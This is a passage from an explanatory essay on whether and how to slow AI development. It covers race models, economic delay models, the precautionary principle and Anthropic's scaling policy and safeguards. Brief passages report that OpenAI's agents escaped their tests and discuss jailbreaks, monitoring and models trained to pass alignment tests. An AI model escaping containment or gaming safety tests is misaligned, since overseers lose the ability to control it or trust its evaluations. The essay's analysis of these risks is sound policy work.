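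*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which Edward Roussel and colleagues published in May 2026, turns this kind of reasoning into a general model. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, and loss of control costs both states *C*. *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. Each state has a safety level, which is the chance that its superintelligence stays under control if it wins. Call a state's own level *s* and its rival's *t*. Its expected payoff is:

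P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*t*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *t*)*C*]

Roussel and colleagues give a state that pauses a safety level of 1 and a state that races a level of 0.85, because they assume a 15% risk of catastrophe, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Racing also raises a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on σ. This parameter measures how far luck decides which state wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two states always wins.

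Their formulas give the following results for two equally matched states. The last row replaces the 15% risk with 5%.

| Assumptions | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, 5% risk | below 2.9 | 2.9 to 5.2 | above 5.2 |

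When *W* is 1, a *C* of 1.6 means that the drop from a safe defeat to losing control is 1.6 times as large as the rise from a safe defeat to a safe win. A government that thought extinction far worse than its rival's supremacy would set *C* well above 1.6. The middle column is the assurance game described earlier, in which each state wants to pause if it expects the other to pause.

A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the other state less willing. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader prefers to pause even if the other state races, and the other state races because the leader's pause gives it the best chance to overtake. Both pause when *C* is above that range.

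The model assumes that a pause removes the whole risk and that somebody goes on to build superintelligence safely, so the paper's "moratorium" is closer to very careful development than to a halt. This makes the paper more useful than its title suggests to people who want neither a halt nor unrestrained progress. But it leaves out the option most of them favour, which is to continue development while spending more on safety. Roussel and colleagues expect this option to be rational under some narrow set of conditions, but they have not worked out which. They also treat the race as a single decision by two states, and suspect that more states would make a moratorium harder.

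They argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising, but their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and summits from 2023 and 2024, and public worry does not always change what a government does. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Their algebra does not depend on any of this, and it is enough to refute the claim that slowing down is *always* against a state's interest. But nobody knows what value of *C* the American and Chinese governments would choose.

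### Carlsmith's case for brakes

Carlsmith's case for "capability restraint" starts from the possibility that alignment research will need more time than unrestrained development allows. Anyone who accepts this possibility but rules out slowing down has, in effect, no plan for surviving it. Carlsmith therefore wants governments and companies to start building mechanisms for a slowdown, so that they can use them if the evidence gets worse. People can support this preparation without believing that AI is already moving too fast. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

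Carlsmith concedes that restraining AI development carries several risks, and he worries most about concentration of power. A domestic regulator can approve AI systems without building any, just as an aviation authority approves aircraft. No neutral authority can do this between countries, so restraint could end in a single international project, or in one country becoming strong enough to impose its rules on the rest. Democracies could also lose their lead to authoritarian states. To be sure nobody was secretly improving algorithms, governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith finds much more frightening than inspections of data centres.

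Delay also leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers that safe superintelligence might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Carlsmith roughly estimates that another year of waiting must lower the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worth it. He thinks each year of delay would easily meet that threshold for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. He rejects demands for a formal proof of safety because at some point waiting for more certainty becomes more dangerous than going ahead.

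Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint but accepts that in practice its costs could outweigh its benefits, even if a significant risk of misalignment remains. This position allows a company like his employer to continue for now, but it also commits him to supporting a slowdown if the evidence shows it is necessary and there is a workable way to do it.

### Asking for less than one wants

Some people privately want AI progress to stop but campaign for milder measures. According to Connor Leahy and Gabe, two campaigners against the race to build human-level AI, writing in 2023, these people think a halt would be great but infeasible, so they argue for something feasible instead. They also fear that politicians would take them less seriously if they sounded extreme, so they are careful about what they say, while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Gabe call this lying anyway, because it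 predictably gives people false beliefs.

They also think it defeats its own purpose. People had often told them that most of the AI safety community did not want an immediate halt, and that there was an acceptable way to keep building larger models. If each expert keeps quiet because the others do, a halt will look less popular than it is. Carlsmith makes a similar point about countries. If each assumes the other will never cooperate, both will race, and the assumption will come true.

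One reader replied that somebody can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. This is dishonest only if the campaigner hides the preference for $20. Another reader doubted that most of the people accused wanted a halt, and feared that critics would start treating honest disagreement as dishonesty. Both replies are right, but the readers' comments also include an example that supports Leahy and Gabe. Sam Altman once wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When US senators pressed him in May 2023 about his worst fears, he said only that "we cause significant harm to the world".

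People can coherently and honestly ask for less than they want, but they should state both what they want and what they are asking for. This may harm them less than they expect, since so many people signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

A related view is that wanting a stop is more coherent than wanting a pause. If nobody knows how to align superintelligence, a short pause only postpones the danger, and some people suspect that those who ask for one really want a stop and have softened it for the public. But a lasting stop might require governments to dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips, which looks close to impossible. The argument against a short pause also assumes that people learn nothing useful during it. If researchers get better at detecting deception, or governments set up inspections, they will be in a stronger position when development resumes. Rather than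 rely on one pause, Carlsmith prefers safety conditions at every new level of capability, which officials could adjust if secret projects were catching up.

### The precautionary principle

People who want to act on a danger before scientists have confirmed it often appeal to the precautionary principle. Its many versions differ in how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence is required, and what people should do in response. A well-known weak version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 environment summit. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Nearly everyone can accept this. Applied to AI, it answers the objection that nobody has proved the danger, but it doesn't settle how much caution is justified.

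The Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by a group of academics and environmental campaigners, is much stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and places the burden of proof on those who want to carry on the activity. For AI, this would mean something like PauseAI's demand for a guarantee of safety before training resumes.

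In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including regulation and doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. Building advanced AI might lead to loss of control. Halting it might leave people to die of diseases that AI would have cured, or let a less careful country build it first. A rule against risking serious harm therefore forbids both. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they apply it to the risks they notice.

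Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, accepts that the principle needs limits. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) he applies it only where it makes sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following John Rawls, he gives three conditions:

- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option secures.
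- The other options could have outcomes that nobody should accept.

Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can justify a policy by imagining a far-fetched disaster.

Loss of control over AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Experts' estimates of its probability differ enormously, and extinction is plainly unacceptable. The main dispute is whether loss of control is realistic, though that has been much easier to believe since OpenAI's agents escaped their tests. The condition about gains is difficult for supporters of a halt, because someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what AI could do. A two-year delay gives up much less than a permanent ban. The cautious option must also have a tolerable worst case, and a halt that led to war between nuclear powers would fail that condition. Gardiner's version therefore supports limited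 delays better than it supports a halt at any price.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher of science, answers Sunstein more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a precaution is acceptable only if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also rule it out. An American halt might fail this test if it handed the lead to a less careful country, while mandatory safety testing would probably pass. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes, so he and his critics disagree less than they first appear to. Both would still have to compare the dangers of a particular precaution with the dangers of going without it.

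### A promise to stop

Amodei says he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In the same sentence he calls stopping AI development infeasible. These remarks are consistent because Anthropic can stop its own AI development even though it cannot stop everyone else's.

It is less clear why Anthropic would keep the promise, since it has argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. Keeping it would make good sense if Amodei came to think that *nobody* could build superintelligence safely. The result would then be a disaster whether or not an authoritarian state got there first, so Anthropic would have little reason to keep racing. However, stopping would not by itself save anyone from the companies that carried on.

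Now suppose Amodei concluded that Anthropic had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and that its rivals had a 30% chance. By ordinary standards, Anthropic would be building something terribly unsafe. But the argument about who is in front would still favour continuing, because Anthropic would be the safer developer. Amodei has not said what the company would do in this situation, or how high the risk must be before he would say that safe development is impossible. This situation is also more likely than one in which he concludes that safety is impossible, because evidence about AI risk seldom proves that.

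Olson thinks Amodei should have stopped already. In television interviews, Amodei had agreed with a former employee, Jacob Coxon, who wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Olson says anyone who really believed this would halt the most advanced research, and that Amodei "wants it both ways". But "could" might mean a chance of one in a thousand or one in three, so agreeing with Coxon does not settle whether the risk is high enough to justify stopping.

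The more serious problem is that Amodei has strong reasons not to change his mind. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's whole strategy depends on good practice and moderate caution being able to make AI acceptably safe. If that were false, the company would have spent years speeding up a technology that nobody should build. A promise that depends on the promiser's beliefs is weak when the promiser has so much to lose by changing them. The promise would be stronger if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would make it stop, and let someone outside the company decide whether that evidence had appeared.

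## Economic models of how fast to go

Anyone who promises to slow down when AI looks too dangerous has to decide how much danger justifies how much delay. Economists have built models of this choice, and most elaborate on one trade-off. Waiting gives people time to make AI safer but postpones its benefits.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Launching a powerful AI system today carries a probability *p* of catastrophe. Safety research lowers this at a rate *k*, so after a delay of *T* years the risk is *p*·e^(−*kT*). Each year of delay costs *m*, measured on the same scale. If *m* is 0.01, people would accept one extra percentage point of risk to avoid waiting another year. The best delay makes this total as small as possible:

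*p*·e^(−*kT*) + *mT*

Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year lowers the risk by more than *m*. That stops being true at

*T** = (1/*k*)·ln(*kp*/*m*)

and if *kp* is below *m* to begin with, the best delay is zero.

With *p* = 0.2, *k* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.01, *T** is about 6 years, by which time the risk has fallen from 20% to 3.3%. With *p* = 0.02, *k* = 0.1 and the same *m*, the first year of waiting would reduce the risk by only about 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the one-point loss from waiting, so *T** is zero.

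Delay pays only if the time reduces risk. If *k* is zero, waiting just postpones the same gamble, even when *p* is 0.9. (Someone facing those odds might prefer never to launch, an option the formula leaves out.) Very fast safety progress also shortens the wait, because the work is soon done. Keeping *p* at 0.2 and *m* at 0.01:

| *k* | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 20% |
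| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 10% |
| 0.3 | 6.0 years | 3.3% |
| 1 | 3.0 years | 1% |

The best delay is also very sensitive to *m*, so two people who agree completely about the danger can still favor delays that differ by many years. Carlsmith's rough threshold, that a year of waiting should remove 0.1 to 1 percentage point of risk, puts *m* between 0.001 and 0.01. At 0.001, the 6-year delay becomes nearly 14 years, and in the case where the best delay was zero, it rises to about 7 years.

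### Learning about harm

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that nobody knows at first whether a new technology is dangerous. They model how quickly an economy should adopt the technology and do not address how quickly laboratories should develop it.

Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and a sector that has switched may be unable to go back. Schools, for example, might find it impossible to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely. If people start out 50% sure that a disaster is coming, and such disasters arrive at a rate of 10% a year, they will be 27% sure after ten years without one.

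A sector should switch when

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη·[*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − α)·*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, which is the product of the belief that a disaster is coming (μ), its rate of arrival (λ), the chance of getting stuck (η) and the size of the loss. That loss is the old technology's lost output plus the lasting damage. Here *d* is the damage per unit of quality, ρ is the discount rate and the *g*'s are growth rates.

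The least harmful sectors should therefore switch first, and the rest should follow, slowly at first and then faster as confidence grows. More surprisingly, after a certain date a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, if its capacity for damage grows along with its abilities. As *g*ₙ approaches ρ, the last term in the formula grows without limit. A short delay sacrifices little of the total benefit, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

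Companies that bear only part of the damage from a new technology will adopt it too soon. Acemoglu and Lensman show that separate taxes for each sector could correct this. A government that cannot manage such taxes can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely enough.

They assume that society learns at the same rate whether or not anybody uses the technology. Joshua Gans, another economist, questions this in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). If people discover harms mainly by using AI, slower adoption also slows learning, so faster adoption may be better, especially if they can reverse course later.

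Which assumption is better depends on the harm. A school can try a chatbot for a term and then drop it. Loss of control can begin inside a developer before any customer has used the system, as the escape of OpenAI's agents showed, and it may be impossible to undo. So Gans's argument is a good reason to use existing models early and in limited ways, but not to hurry to build stronger ones. When a regulator doesn't know how it will learn, or whether the laboratories will share what they know, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) recommends a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on experimentation. Together, these give the best guarantee if learning goes as badly as it can.

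### How much risk growth can justify

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for getting richer. In the simplest model in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, advanced AI makes consumption grow by *g* = 10% a year but has a probability δ of ending humanity in each year of use. Society should keep using it until

*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a person, so *v* is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less to them.

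How quickly wellbeing rises with consumption depends on risk aversion. When risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When it is 2 or above, no amount of consumption can raise wellbeing past a fixed limit.

| Yearly extinction risk | Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
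| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

When the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so society should not start. Raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% therefore changes the optimal choice from accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction to not using the technology at all. Jones admits that both yearly risks are "completely made up".

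Jones makes one big exception to the caution in the lower rows. If AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives, people are weighing lives saved against lives risked, and the declining value of extra money is no longer a reason for caution. Even a cautious society might then accept a large risk.

The yearly risk in this simple model never falls, so waiting achieves nothing. Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's model also examines pauses. In August 2025 Houlden corrected a coding error that had affected the results on pauses, and with the new code some pauses were worthwhile after all.

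### Superintelligence for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from Jones's exception and counts only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average, but could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once then beats never launching as long as (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *p* is the chance that launching kills everyone. This holds for any *p* below 97%. Bostrom compares launching to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

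The 97% is easy to misuse. It compares launching now with never launching, but most people who worry about AI would accept a delay. It also relies on the enormous gain in lifespan: if superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%. Bostrom treats the comparison as a first step and goes on to ask how long to wait. The best delay is

*T** = (1/*k*)·ln[*p*(*d*₀ + *k*)/(*d*₀ − *d*₁)]

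where *d*₀ is the present death rate of 1/40 a year and *d*₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400. This is very close to the formula in the illustration, with deaths during the wait as the cost of delay. For *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.3 it gives 3.3 years instead of 6, because a 2.5% chance of dying each year is a higher price than the illustration's 1%.

Bostrom's results for a range of assumptions include these:

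| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system, so a pause just before launch should achieve the most. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast development and then a wait. In one scenario, the system is due in five years and the risk today is 20%. If people could choose when to finish the system and when to launch it, the best plan would be to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

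Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads the paper as a case for acceleration and calls that position "abhorrent". Bostrom says the analysis does not support any particular policy, but Häggström is right that this scenario favours speeding up. However, the plan requires people to rush for years and then stop when the temptation to launch is greatest. If they rushed but failed to stop, they would be worse off than if they had never tried the plan.

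The narrow moral view matters just as much. If future generations count, a catastrophe is far worse relative to a year's delay, which makes *m* tiny. Bostrom acknowledges this and cites his 2003 paper, in which very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction. When a LessWrong reader complained that the calculation assumed away most of the moral problems, Bostrom replied that concern for existing people was one part of a plausible view and worth studying separately.

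Bostrom also lets developers test the system during the pause and choose the launch date based on the results. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly increases the risk. Testing leaves people better off in every scenario, but only if decision-makers act on the results.

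### Promising both safety and speed

Regulators are more likely to set limits than to calculate an ideal launch date. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University (not the Gans mentioned above), studies two such limits in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan asks when a regulator can promise both that the danger in any month will stay below a ceiling and that no AI milestone will arrive more than a year late. The deadline exists because a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped.

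Most of the numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It covers the time between an AI that automates software engineering and one that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Gan's developer spends half of its compute on improving capabilities, 5% on safety research and the rest on customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. The danger in any month is

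(danger of running the current model + danger per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Gan then works out what the two promises require:

1. Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research must therefore halve the danger nearly six times.
2. Even with all its compute on safety, the developer needs 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months altogether.
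3. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the original 18 plus 12.
4. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no policy can keep both promises.

Gan also describes a policy that can keep them. The developer first spends a year using all its compute for safety research, while its compute quadruples. It can then follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%.

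The plan leaves customers with no service for 30 months, which Gan counts as a 13% loss of service value over five years. That figure seems too low, because a company with no customers would struggle to pay for the extra compute the plan depends on. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of safety work at the start would be enough. Customers would keep some service afterwards, and the five-year loss would be 4.1%.

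The ceiling limits the total risk only loosely. It amounts to about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and if the danger stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77%. The total is 8% because the danger is below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator who cares about the total would do better to limit it directly.

In Gan's model, slowing down can also raise the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, holding capability research to 7.7% of compute raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer living with dangerous models. By contrast, an early one-year pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, because the developer restarts with more compute and gets through the most dangerous stages faster. This result assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the danger of each month's advances. People who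 worry about an overhang think sudden progress is more dangerous than that.

Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year pause that moves research compute to safety does the most good at the start, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If safety research instead becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by then, the best time to pause is month 9. But waiting until then lowers the risk by only about 3 percentage points more than pausing at once. So the late pause Bostrom favors is much better than an early one only if researchers learn very much faster near the end.

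### Why competing developers go too fast

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the same scenario but lets three companies choose their own speeds. An earlier finish gives a company a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. A company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the danger, added up over the whole period, by at least

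*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of companies and *r* is the monthly discount rate. *r* is multiplied by *N* because each company considers only its own share of the harm. κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, the required reduction is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Under a rule that bound all three companies, it would be only 0.25%, because somebody wins the prize however slowly they all go.

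| | Compute spent on capability research | Time taken | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down alone | 0.06%, rivals 35% | varies by company | 57% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, any delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One company's restraint therefore achieves about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound everyone. The risk from racing also rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 81% with four.

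Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research, then set the strength of competition to produce that result. The model therefore shows only how strong competition would have to be, and cannot prove that competition causes the speed. The 69-month path also requires compute to keep doubling every six months, growing nearly 2,900-fold by the end. Companies seem unlikely to buy so many chips while hardly using them to improve their models. The row with a one-year limit is a better guide to what a common rule might do.

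Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to safety controls and outside audits but to no limit on speed. If the accord led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because safer companies would have less reason to hold back and would race harder. Publishing all capability findings immediately would work better in the model, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

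### Inputs that nobody can measure

The most important number in these models is the rate at which safety research lowers the risk, and nobody has measured it. Gan derives a value from the AI Futures Project's guess, possibly a reasonable one, that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

The starting risk is no better known. Gan uses 75%, but also cites a forecasting group's estimate of 25% for an AI takeover by 2100 and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%. When Gan reruns the model of competing companies at 25%, a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. In Bostrom's table, if safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, the recommendation is to launch now if the starting risk is 5% and to wait more than nine years if it is 50%. No government could responsibly choose a launch date from such a table, but it is useful for checking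 whether someone's beliefs about risk and safety progress fit the delay they recommend.

All these models simplify the costs of slowing down. They leave out the risk of a war over an agreement, or of one government gaining too much power by enforcing it. Bostrom lists several such dangers outside the model, including a pause that exempts national security and so pushes AI work into the military. The models also don't account well for misuse by terrorists, since an aligned AI system may still help them.

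### When rivals do not slow down

The delays these models recommend are mostly those a single decision-maker would choose. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if!"

The illustration at the start shows roughly what happens without it. Suppose the leader would ideally wait 6 years, but a rival will launch in one year if the leader has not. Waiting that year lowers the leader's combined loss from risk and delay from 0.20 to about 0.16, which is two-fifths of the gain from the ideal delay. If the leader waits any longer, the rival launches first. If that rival has done no safety work, the risk goes back up to 20% and the leader's year was wasted. So a rival that keeps going makes the best delay much shorter, but not zero.

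Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the present lead at only a few months. In the illustration, a four-month wait would lower the risk only from 20% to 18%.

A leader could also share its safety research with its rivals. Developers with safer systems have less reason to wait, which would offset some of the benefit. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, warned that selfish developers might become so much more willing to take chances that spreading safety techniques would not always reduce the risk. Gan's numbers are more encouraging. If safety research became 25% more productive for all three racing companies, they would speed up, cancelling only about a quarter of the improvement.

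## Company policies that tie each step to safety tests

A company that promises to wait until a condition is met does not have to guess the best length of a delay. Companies have tried this kind of staged development since September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on when it may train and release stronger models. Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026, so its history is a good test of whether such promises last.

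### How the policy was meant to work

The early versions of the policy had four steps:

1. Anthropic names a capability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon.
2. It tests new models for that capability.
3. If a model has the capability, Anthropic must apply a stricter set of safeguards.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, it stops until they are.

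Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 added protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to fill them in once it knew more. The fourth step was the promise to pause. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the first version of the policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

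People call these policies if-then commitments, and Holden Karnofsky made the general case for them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Suppose one executive expects that next year AI will be able to help a novice build a biological weapon, and another expects this in 20 years. Both can promise to have safeguards ready before they release such a model. The second executive expects the promise to constrain the company very little for 20 years. A six-month pause, by contrast, delays everyone by six months whatever they believe. If-then commitments also ease the Collingridge dilemma, because a company chooses its response early, while promising is easy, and acts only when the evidence arrives.

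The policy also gave Anthropic's staff a reason to finish the safeguards, since a launch could depend on them. Anthropic (2026) says this pressure led to better classifiers, the programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks.

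The case for if-then commitments depends on the tests showing when a model has reached the threshold and on the company keeping its promise when doing so becomes expensive.

### Biological weapons, from threshold to safeguard

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could kill on a catastrophic scale. The higher one concerns expert-backed teams and weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic revised the wording of the higher threshold in May.

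Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a terrorist succeed. Developers start with quick tests of biological knowledge, which Anthropic's models now mostly pass. Anthropic can therefore no longer argue that the risk is low, but the results do not prove that it is high, since a person who knows the right answers may still fail in a laboratory. Researchers therefore also run uplift trials, which compare how people perform with and without a model's help.

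The trials have given mixed results. In one that Anthropic reported in 2025, people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a study of 153 novices in a real laboratory, found that AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. That is reassuring about mid-2025 models, but developers had released stronger ones by the time the results came out. Anthropic complains that this kind of delay leaves a "zone of ambiguity".

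Anthropic decided to act as if the threshold had been reached and switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), the document that describes the model and its tests, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold.

The safeguards come in layers. Anthropic (2026) lists them in the history of its policy, as it planned them in 2024:

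- Access controls decide who may use a model with fewer restrictions, such as a vetted safety researcher.
- Classifiers check each request and answer in real time, and can interrupt an answer while the model is writing it.
- Slower monitoring looks through past conversations for anything the classifiers missed.
- A response team patches new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round the safeguards.

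Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the outsiders combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounty programmes that ran from April to September.

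The policy has worked best at its lower threshold. Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed it, but the safeguards were affordable enough to apply anyway. Acting under the same uncertainty would be much harder if the threshold required the company to stop training. It might be paused most of the time if it stopped whenever it could not rule out danger, but waiting for proof could mean stopping too late.

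### Companies set and mark their own tests

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a risk assessment is good enough, and both work for a company that loses money if they decide it isn't. An outside review is compulsory only when a report both covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews and has had to approve the reviewers.

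Companies can also change the tests. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of testing three days late, then revised its policy to lengthen the interval between rounds from three months to six. The revision also dropped the rule that tests must leave a sixfold safety margin below a threshold, because nobody knew how to measure such a margin. In May 2025, the month ASL-3 first took effect, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders.

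Some of these changes were sensible. A test written in 2023 would be useless for a model in 2026, and rushed testing can be worse than less frequent testing. But outsiders cannot easily tell a correction from an excuse when the company making the change benefits from it. Anthropic logs its changes publicly, which helps critics object to them but gives critics no power to block them.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has examined how well Anthropic assesses its own work. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The argument rests on separate claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment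 is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from milder kinds.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

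The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review is reasonably good evidence that the July models were safe enough, but it also points to a problem for the policy. A safety case that depends on models being weak stops working as they improve, and it would then have to rely on its other parts, which METR does not think are strong enough to support it.

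Better auditors would only partly solve this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor can check that a company ran the tests it promised without knowing whether the results are good evidence about the risk.

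### The February 2026 revision

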